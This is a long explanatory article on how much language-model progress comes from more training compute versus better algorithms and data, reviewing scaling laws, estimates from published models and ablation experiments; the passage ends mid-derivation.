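# Better methods or more computing power: what drives progress in language models, and where comparisons with the brain mislead

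## What counts as scale and what counts as better methods

A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. Language models improve because developers use more computing power for each generation, which is called scaling, and because they find better algorithms and data, which achieve more with the same computing power. How much each has contributed is still disputed. The answer matters for forecasts because scaling needs chips, electricity and money, while a good idea may need very little once someone has had it. However, some ideas may only help in huge training runs.

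### Compute, loss and the scaling law

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and a part of the training program called the optimizer adjusts the parameters to give the correct tokens higher probabilities. In post-training, developers train the model further on worked examples, on human feedback, and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a reward.

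The usual score for pre-training is the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.95 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model it comes to roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more text. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. One of their three methods was to fit a formula,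 a scaling law, to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers fit to the observed losses. Both exponents are well below 1, and each doubling of parameters or text lowers the loss by less than the one before.

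Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs from the colours of a published graph and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants, and their fitting program had stopped too early. Their formula implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, while their other two methods gave about 20. The refit agrees with the ratio of 20 and gives E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. These values are still estimates, and the standard error on B is more than half of B itself.

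They are still good enough to show how the formula works. Gopher, an earlier model from DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the refitted constants, its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00. The model was large enough but was trained on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Although the predicted losses differ by only about 0.03, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

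Scale means a larger compute budget, and a better method is whatever lowers the loss that a given budget can reach. Chinchilla counts as a better method. It was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, but with the same compute, which its developers had learned to divide better between model size and training text. An improved architecture or optimizer also lowers the loss, by changing the constants in the formula. Cleaner data does the same, although people don't ordinarily call it an algorithm.

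Much of the literature uses "algorithmic progress" for any fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. One researcher prefers "software progress", arguing in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter of contributors' personal views published by the research organisation Epoch AI, that better data may account for most of the gain. Below, "software progress" means the whole gain and "algorithmic progress" means the part due to architecture, optimizer and training recipe.

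### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Losses and test scores are awkward units for comparing improvements, so researchers convert improvements into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe the conversion in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers first measure the performance of two models that used the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to match the improved model. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C.

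A training run of 10^25 FLOP that uses a method with a gain of 3 reaches the loss that the old method would have reached with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That larger figure is the run's effective compute, although the run still performs only 10^25 FLOP. If the developer also uses ten times as much compute, effective compute rises thirtyfold, because the gains from scale and methods multiply. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, extrapolated far beyond the runs used to fit them, a gain of 3 at 10^25 FLOP would lower the loss from about 1.912 to 1.895. This reduction is small, but achieving it with the new method saves two thirds of the very large computing bill that the old method would require.

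Davidson and colleagues warn that if a method raises a model's score on one benchmark as much as five times the compute would, it may still be less useful overall than that much extra compute. Learning to use a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic, while a bigger training run tends to help with nearly everything.

A graph can show this, with training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase, and loss on the vertical axis. The old method appears as a line sloping down to the right, and the new method as a second line below it. The vertical distance between the lines is the improvement in loss at equal compute, and the horizontal distance is the compute-equivalent gain. If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same for small and large runs, so a single number describes the innovation.

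The lines for the old and new methods need not be parallel. If the new line falls more steeply, the gain grows with compute, for example from 3 at 10^21 FLOP to 30 at 10^25 (invented numbers), and the innovation is scale-dependent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with C. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* classifies many past improvements in pre-training as scale-dependent.

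When a method's advantage over an older one grows with scale, there is no clean way to divide the gain between methods and scale. Suppose nobody invents a new method for some years while budgets grow ten-thousandfold. In the hypothetical example, the measured gain over the old method still rises from 3 to 30, and a statistician who compares the efficiency of models by date will see rapid progress in methods.

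The usual estimates of algorithmic progress are especially likely to mislead when the benefit of better methods depends on scale, because researchers seldom observe that progress directly. Instead, they count as progress whatever rise in capability extra compute fails to explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more capital and labour. It also describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, so improving algorithms on fixed hardware soon stops raising capability. Many models instead assume that better methods give the same proportional benefit at every scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), for instance, combines algorithms and data into one constant multiplier on pre-training compute.

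### How the measurement began

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made the first well-known measurement of this kind, for image recognition. They counted the operations needed to train later networks from scratch to the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy. Over the same period, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given a factor of 11.

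The figure of 44 is sensitive to choices about training and measurement. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the photographs, and Hernandez and Brown note that counting only those 62 would have lowered the figure to 30. A small change to the later networks' training schedule often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

They also multiplied their result by the growth in computing budgets. The largest training runs used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and methods had improved 25-fold by then, so effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold. Scale was by far the larger factor, even though the 25-fold improvement in methods was more than most of their colleagues had expected.

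### Other kinds of efficiency

The compute-equivalent gain measures training efficiency, which is easy to confuse with inference efficiency, the efficiency of running a finished model. Inference takes more compute per token as the number of parameters grows. The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter ignores this because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, it only minimises the loss for a given training budget. A company with millions of users would rather have a smaller model trained on more text, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers of deployed models rarely stick to the ratio. By the refitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would match Chinchilla's predicted loss after about 3.6 trillion tokens. It would need some 30% more training compute, which makes it the worse choice by training efficiency alone, but it would then use about half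 as much compute for every token it handled.

Using more compute for each answer can also substitute for training compute. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that generates 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and has a second model, a verifier, pick the best. On one benchmark, this improved performance as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

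Sample efficiency is a matter of data: how little a learner needs in order to reach a given competence. A method can save data and waste compute. In the measurements of Hernandez and Brown, a network called VGG-11 reached AlexNet's accuracy after 12 passes through the photographs, where AlexNet had taken 90. That is 7.5 times fewer looks at pictures. But VGG-11 did about ten times as much arithmetic per picture, so it ended up using about 1.4 times AlexNet's compute. (Both networks had the same collection of photographs. VGG-11 saved on repetitions, and a learner that managed with fewer distinct photographs would be sample-efficient in the stricter sense.)

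For text, some researchers now make this trade on purpose. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) argues that available compute grows much faster than available text, and explores how to use the surplus compute to get a better model from the same data, for example by training several models and combining their predictions. The scaling law above helps little here because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, it treats a token the model reads for the fifth time exactly like a new one.

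Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a capability that some model already has. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures it by drawing a line through the models that used the least computing power of their time to reach a given level of capability. The line can fall very fast while the best models improve slowly. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that has already been built.

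The study of AlexNet also measured catch-up, and Hernandez and Brown thought it therefore missed most of the progress. A comparison of existing models can't show how much compute new methods save on results that older methods never achieved. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2010 would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, because nobody had enough to try. Hernandez and Brown guessed that an early game-playing system might have needed at least a thousand times more compute to play Go at the level of AlphaGo, the program that later beat the leading professionals.

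### The dispute, and why the brain comes into it

The classic argument for scale is a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which use ever more computation work best in the end. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what people knew about the task. This helped for a while, but once researchers applied search or learning on a massive scale, the hand-built knowledge proved irrelevant or even counterproductive.

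The search and learning methods that Sutton's essay favors are themselves algorithms, although people often cite the essay as if it set computing power against algorithms. Sutton objects to methods that stop improving as computation gets cheaper, and a scale-dependent innovation is the sort of method he recommends. The essay's evidence is four well-chosen histories, with no measurements, so it doesn't show how much of the progress since 2019 came from bigger budgets and how much from better use of them.

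More recently, some people have claimed that better methods now outpace scale. They cite Chinchilla, which in their view was worth a factor of about four alone, and the continuing gains from prompting and fine-tuning, and they contrast these with the slower growth of the largest models. Several published estimates do suggest that methods are improving rapidly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three, and in all of them the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. However, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of one of those estimates, concluded that growth in compute contributed more to progress between 2012 and 2023 than better algorithms did.

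The human brain seems to do far better than language models on some of these measures. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. People draw opposite forecasts from this. Some conclude that methods could improve enormously, and that a single discovery might bring much of the improvement quickly. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a fairly simple and much more powerful method that nobody has found yet. Sceptics answer that neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm, if it has one, and that the next ten years may be no different. Sutton warns that, historically, "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run", though he also wants machines that can discover things as people do. Both forecasts assume that words, watts and synapses can fairly be compared with tokens, power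 use and parameters. Anyone who doubts the comparison but still expects large gains from better methods needs evidence from the models themselves.

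## Estimates from the record of published models

The cheapest way to measure progress is to study the public record, because researchers don't have to train any models. This is one reason most published rates of progress come from such studies. Developers have released hundreds of language models since 2012, and for many of them researchers know, or can guess, how much compute the training took, how well the model scores on some test and when it came out. If later models reach the same scores with less compute, methods or data have improved. The studies' central estimates run from a little under threefold to sixtyfold a year, and much of that spread comes from how researchers analyse the record.

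### Two ways to use the record

The simpler way is to hold the score fixed. A researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and keeps only the later models that reached it with less compute than every model before them. The researcher then plots the compute of these models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, and the slope of a straight line fitted to the points gives the yearly reduction in compute. Since hardly any two models score exactly the same, the researcher has to accept a range of scores.

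This method assumes very little about how compute turns into capability, but it discards most of the data, and the slope of a line fitted to only three or four points is very uncertain. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a careless analyst would extrapolate this to an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, per year.

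The other way is regression. The researcher puts all the models in, writes down a formula in which performance depends on compute and release date, and looks for the constants that fit best. Suppose the formula is

performance = k · ln(compute) + g · (years)

Then a year of better methods is worth a factor of e^(g/k) in compute. The main source of error is k, the benefit of extra compute. If the fitted k is half its true value, the yearly factor is squared, so a true factor of 3 comes out as 9. But k is hard to estimate because recent models also tend to be large, and when date and compute rise together, it is hard to tell from the data which of them raised the score.

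### Eleven years of next-token prediction

For their 2024 study of pre-training, Ho and colleagues used regression. They gathered over 400 models with results on three long-lived collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models came with everything the formula needed: test loss, date, parameters and training tokens. To stop one team's many variants from dominating, they kept at most three models per paper, which cost them about 50 more. Their formula is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues with a clock added to each term:

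L = (A/N^α) · e^(−at) + (B/D^β) · e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Each year of progress multiplies the penalty for having only D training tokens by e^(−b), which has the same effect as multiplying D by e^(b/β). The parameter term works the same way, with a and α. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so multiplying the two yearly gains gives the yearly gain in effective compute. Ho and colleagues left out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

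"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tested around 90 versions of a formula for predicting loss and judged each by how well it predicted models held out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best gives a halving time of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Using updated data, Epoch AI now estimates a factor of about 3 a year, with a much less certain range of 1.5 to 64.

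If the pooled rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. The compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold over the same period, which accounts for a little under two thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues say they did not observe even a 10,000-fold reduction anywhere in their data.

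They also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. They switched on the improvements between two models one at a time, in every possible order, and averaged how much each one lowered the predicted error. Depending on the pair of models, compute and data scaling accounted for 60–95% of the gain and algorithms for 5–40%. Between a simple recurrent network of 2012 and a better one of 2016, more efficient use of parameters and data supplied about 41% of the gain. It supplied about 7% between GPT-3 and a 2018 model that was one of the first of its type to use the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. The share fell because computing budgets had started to grow much faster, while the rate of improvement in methods did not clearly fall.

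The formula's weakness is that it assumes developers who train models in the same month have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how the estimate can be biased if they don't. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but only the data is visible, so the fit overestimates the value of data. This makes β too large, and since the yearly gain depends on b divided by β, the fit underestimates progress. But a developer with much better methods may already be ahead and feel no need to buy more data, in which case the regression overstates progress.

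Whitfill tested this on simulated losses, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. He set true progress in data efficiency at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking these magnitudes seriously, because they depend on how much he let developers differ.

The bias can run either way, but Whitfill has one piece of evidence suggesting that the 2024 regression overestimated efficiency gains. In controlled experiments, where every run uses the same algorithm, β is about 0.37, while the regression put it at about 0.04. If the regression's β is nine times too small, its growth rate of efficiency is nine times too high, and the yearly gain is about 1.1-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

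Whitfill calls this a first pass, and it is probably much too harsh. The 2024 formula has no E, the floor towards which the real loss curve flattens, so it can only imitate the flattening with a small exponent. This effect is strong. In the formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, β is 0.366, but near Gopher's size total loss falls with extra text as though the exponent were about 0.02, even without any selection. Leaving out the floor shrinks b along with β, so their ratio can stay roughly the same, and Ho and colleagues report that including E made no practical difference to their doubling times. The general objection still holds for every study of this type, since none can measure how good a developer's methods are. Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone*, has called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own work.

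### Many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on old Wikipedia text says little about a modern assistant, and benchmarks that do test useful skills tend to wear out within a year or two, because the best models get nearly everything right. The *Rosetta Stone* study gets around this by combining 38 benchmarks. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

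score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models. On the resulting scale the original GPT-4 sits at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Converting capability to efficiency requires k, the gain in capability from extra compute. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each family has four models of different sizes trained by the same recipe, so that only compute differed. The average k was 0.168. At constant compute, the capability of the leading models rose by 0.297 units a year, so the yearly gain in efficiency is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

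The precision of that division is misleading. Taken one at a time, the three Llama families give yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20, and the intervals together stretch from 1 to 50. The researchers distrust the 20, but they found no good reason to throw it out. They also tried other routes to the number:

| Method in the *Rosetta Stone* study | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
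| k from Llama families, most efficient models | 9 | 3–40 |
| Fixed bands of capability | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
| Plain regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |
| k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5 | 2.6–4.8 |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |

The researchers expected the estimates in the last two rows to be low, because estimating k from models of all dates attributes to compute some of the progress that came from better methods. Plain regression should separate the two effects only if compute and date aren't too closely correlated, but they are. The narrow intervals in the lower rows are therefore weak evidence that those estimates are accurate.

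If the main estimate is right, a bit over half of the yearly rise in the best models' capability (0.297 out of 0.55) would have happened with a constant compute budget. This fraction is rough because the two figures come from slightly different sets of models. Still, the share due to methods is much larger than in the 2024 study.

Training aimed at benchmarks could inflate all of these estimates. If developers train their models for well-known tests, scores rise faster than ability, and the excess looks like better methods. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks whose scores leading developers publish with benchmarks those developers ignore. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size. The result is mildly reassuring,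 but it can't rule out that developers train for benchmark-style questions in general, which would raise scores on both groups.

The main method in the December 2025 study of catch-up progress by Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the one in the fixed-band row of the table. The median of his fitted slopes is a 16-fold yearly reduction in compute, or a halving every 2.9 months. The 60 in his title comes from giving more weight to higher capability levels. He did this partly because people rarely build or test weak models any more, so the record lacks recent low-compute models at the lower levels. MIRI published his overall forecast for the following year as a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

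The *Rosetta Stone* results cast doubt on that weighting. Its two highest bands each gave only a twofold yearly reduction, while reductions of 300- and 400-fold came from bands at or below the level of the original GPT-4, so weighting the higher bands more heavily would lower its estimate. With between 6 and 12 models in a band, neither pattern deserves much trust. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone*, did agree with the more modest claim, accepting in a discussion of Scher's results that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

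Catch-up rates are very useful for estimating how soon a small company could reproduce today's best model, but, partly because of distillation, they are weaker evidence of what produced that model.

### Scale at the frontier

The largest of these studies reached a very different conclusion about the best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. If y is the fraction of correct answers after a correction for guessing, the formula is

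ln(y/(1−y)) = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Ten times more compute raises the log-odds of a right answer by 0.789. At equal compute, and after adjusting for who made them, models from July 2024 or later have log-odds 0.692 higher than models from before October 2023. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.877, so progress shared across the field had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.877, or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.4-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

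(There is an oddity in the coefficients. The middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, gets 0.702, slightly more than the last one. Read literally, all the shared progress happened early and none afterwards. The standard errors are large enough to hide some later progress, but the regression hardly supports a smooth yearly rate.)

At the frontier, compute matters far more than the factor of 7.5. The best-scoring model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times more compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90%. Log-odds rose by 2.5 between the two models. The estimated contributions are 2.9 from extra compute, 0.7 from shared progress and 0.3 from the change of developer, which leaves a remainder of −1.3.

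That last number is equivalent to a factor of about 44 in compute. Relative to Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 scored as if it had been trained with 44 times less compute than estimated. Perhaps OpenAI used its compute inefficiently. But OpenAI has not published how much compute it used, and Mertens and colleagues took their figure from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that compiles estimates. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, and the rest of the fit stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and most of the shortfall would disappear.

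The starting point is also a problem. A 5,000-fold increase over the full two and a half years of data is about 30-fold a year, while the long-run trend is about fourfold. The increase is so large because it starts from Llama 2 70B, which was the best early model in the dataset but not in the world. GPT-4, a much larger training run, came out in March 2023, within the first period.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. In that version, the last frontier model is DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute still makes the largest contribution, 1.5, compared with 0.7 for shared progress. The printed figures for this case contain a mistake, since the four parts add up to 1.2, the stated total is 2.5, and the two models' scores imply 1.8.

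The choice of end points matters so much because the estimate of shared progress stays at a factor of about 7.5 whichever are used. Its share of the combined logarithmic growth of compute and shared progress is 19% if compute grew 5,000-fold and 32% if it grew 80-fold. The share would be 47% if compute had followed the fourfold yearly trend for 20 months. The claim that scale explains 80–90% of frontier performance therefore depends mostly on how much more compute GPT-4.5 used, which is the least certain number in the study.

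The data also stop in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they could not count the compute used to produce the answers. Including these models made scale less important at the frontier, though it was still the most important factor. Every model that advanced the frontier in the *Rosetta Stone* data after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

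Away from the frontier, the same record gives results similar to Scher's. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. Some of this fall comes from differences between developers, and between models from the same developer. Even after adjusting for date and developer, a major developer's model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to perform as well as one at the 90th. Choosing only the model that used the least compute at each date therefore favors models that were efficient by luck, and this bias grows with the number of models to choose from.

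### Whether better methods are the main trend

Gains from compute and from methods multiply, so their logarithms add, and there is a natural way to state how much of a year's growth in effective compute comes from methods. If compute grows by a factor c and methods improve by a factor g, the share is

ln g / (ln g + ln c)

Ho and colleagues took c from earlier work, which found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the start of deep learning, or quadrupled each year. If methods also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and methods supply 1.10/(1.10 + 1.39), or 44%, of the growth. The last column of the table below repeats the calculation assuming that compute only doubles each year.

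| Yearly gain from methods | Share of growth, compute ×4 a year | Share of growth, compute ×2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 61% |
| 4 | 50% | 67% |
| 6 | 56% | 72% |
| 10 | 62% | 77% |
| 50 | 74% | 85% |

Compute has historically grown fourfold a year, so methods account for more of the progress only if they improve faster than that. Nearly every interval in this literature includes the fourfold rate. The 2024 estimate falls below it and the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate falls above it, but neither study can exclude a rate on the other side. A rate of 1.3 is slower than any of the central estimates, but faster than the rate that would remain after Whitfill's ninefold correction.

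Informed guesses also leave open whether methods or compute contributed more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that methods contribute "maybe ~4x/year", according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which would equal the contribution from fourfold annual growth in compute. Amodei can see training runs that outsiders can't, but his guess is hard to weigh without a method behind it. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter and settled on tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. His figure includes post-training, which most of the estimates capture poorly, and he admits that he might give a different figure on another day. If compute grows fourfold a year, his interval implies that methods account for 33% to 74% of progress. Some of that share may come from scale-dependent methods, whose gains grew only because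 compute did.

The argument that methods have already overtaken scaling starts from the AlexNet era. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every 3.4 months, much faster than methods improved. That growth then slowed. AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing system from 2017, remained near the record for years, and by one estimate GPT-4 used only 10 to 20 times more compute six years later. A later analysis, with data through 2022, found that the compute of the largest models doubled about every ten months. For image recognition, better methods halved the compute needed about every nine months. Proponents add Chinchilla and better prompting and fine-tuning, and conclude that methods are now well ahead of scaling.

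These estimates don't establish that methods have improved faster than computing power has grown. If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, methods improve 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than the 2.3-fold annual growth of training compute that doubles every ten months. The nine-month figure comes from a study of image recognition and is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, as Epoch AI reports. The same study credited compute and algorithms with about 45% of progress each. Chinchilla was a one-time correction, which Ho and colleagues value at two- to fourfold depending on the size of the model. Measuring from AlphaGo Zero makes compute growth look slow because that model was unusually large for its time. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 2.5-fold, methods supply 40% of the progress.

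More recent events give the argument more support. Ho remarked in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. According to an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. When compute hardly grows, nearly all progress is due to methods and data by definition, even if progress is slow. GPT-6 will probably use more compute again, according to the same article. One year of flat compute is therefore weak evidence about the trend, and the fourfold figure is based on data that end in 2022.

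No estimate from the second half of 2026 settles how much progress comes from better methods and how much from more computing power. Epoch AI's list has no new study of the yearly rate after Ho's February review, though it includes capability scores for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Researchers can't divide a capability score between methods and scale without knowing the model's training budget, and outsiders mostly have to guess the budgets of the leading proprietary models. Whitfill proposes setting the historical record aside and running experiments in which the researcher decides how much compute each algorithm gets.

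## Experiments that retrain old and new designs

Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs to find the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published models. Their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, which is tiny by the field's standards. At that scale, they measured only about an eightfold gain. They attribute most of the rest to one design change, from the LSTM to the Transformer, whose advantage seems to grow with compute.

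### LSTMs, Transformers and mixtures of experts

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was a leading design for language models before 2017. It processes a passage one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory, which has to hold any earlier information used in later predictions. At each token, small components called gates control how much of the memory to erase, what to write into it and which part to use for the next prediction.

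A Transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token in the passage. In a step called attention, it scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens according to the scores. A feed-forward layer, a small ordinary network, then processes the result at each position, and the model repeats both steps many times. A Transformer can therefore use a name from the first line directly, while an LSTM can use it only if the name is still in its memory.

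Transformers can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time. This makes Transformers much faster on modern chips. The compute-equivalent gain doesn't include this speedup because it is measured in arithmetic operations rather than hours.

A mixture of experts is a Transformer with many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, where an ordinary Transformer has one. A small router picks one or a few experts for each token, so the model can have many more parameters with hardly any more arithmetic per token. Researchers call a Transformer without experts dense because it uses all its parameters for every token.

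### Replacing one component at a time

In an ablation, researchers replace one component of a finished design with an older one, retrain the model and measure how much efficiency it loses. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about one fifty-thousandth as many as GPT-3. For each variant, they tried several learning rates (the size of the optimizer's steps when it adjusts the parameters) and measured the compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. Language models with that loss are very poor, typically giving the right token a probability of about one in 200.

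| Newer component, compared with the older one | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer, not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer, compared with plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions, compared with sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function, compared with GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simpler rescaling (RMSNorm, compared with layer normalisation) | 1.09 |
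| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Each of these changes improves efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of the individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer with all the older components: rescaling, position encoding, activation function and schedule. Based on the product of the individual gains, the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured factor was 1.33. With the step from the LSTM included, the predicted factor is 21.7 and the measured one was 7.9. The researchers compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Old components work better together, so putting them back one at a time exaggerates how much each replacement contributed.

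The size of the shortfall depends a good deal on how it is measured. The factors of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to series of models, while the gains of single components come from individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues report that individual runs would give 2.7 and 5.9 for the two combined steps. On that basis, multiplication predicts about 7.8 for the whole step from the LSTM, not far above 5.9. Multiplying published gains still overstates the total, but perhaps not threefold.

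Either way, the gains in small runs are far below 22,000-fold. From their reading of the literature, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that innovations they did not test, such as mixtures of experts and better ways of cutting text into tokens, add less than another factor of ten. That puts the total gain for small runs below 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

### Why the gain grows with compute

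To see what happens in larger runs, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro Transformers and modern Transformers in a range of sizes. The smallest models had 1.6 million parameters, the largest LSTM about 20 million and the largest Transformer 29 million. They trained every model on the same kind of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter so that no run would stop too early. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, from each loss and fitted a power law to the lowest losses at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

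| Design | Fitted exponent | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14.3% |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 18.5% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19.3% |

The difference in exponents is what makes the gain depend on scale. Suppose the reducible loss is K₁ · C^(−a) for the old design and K₂ · C^(−b) for the new one. If the new design needs only C/f to match what the old one achieves with C, then

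K₁ · C^(−a) = K₂ · (C/f)^(−b)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/b) · C^(1−a/b)

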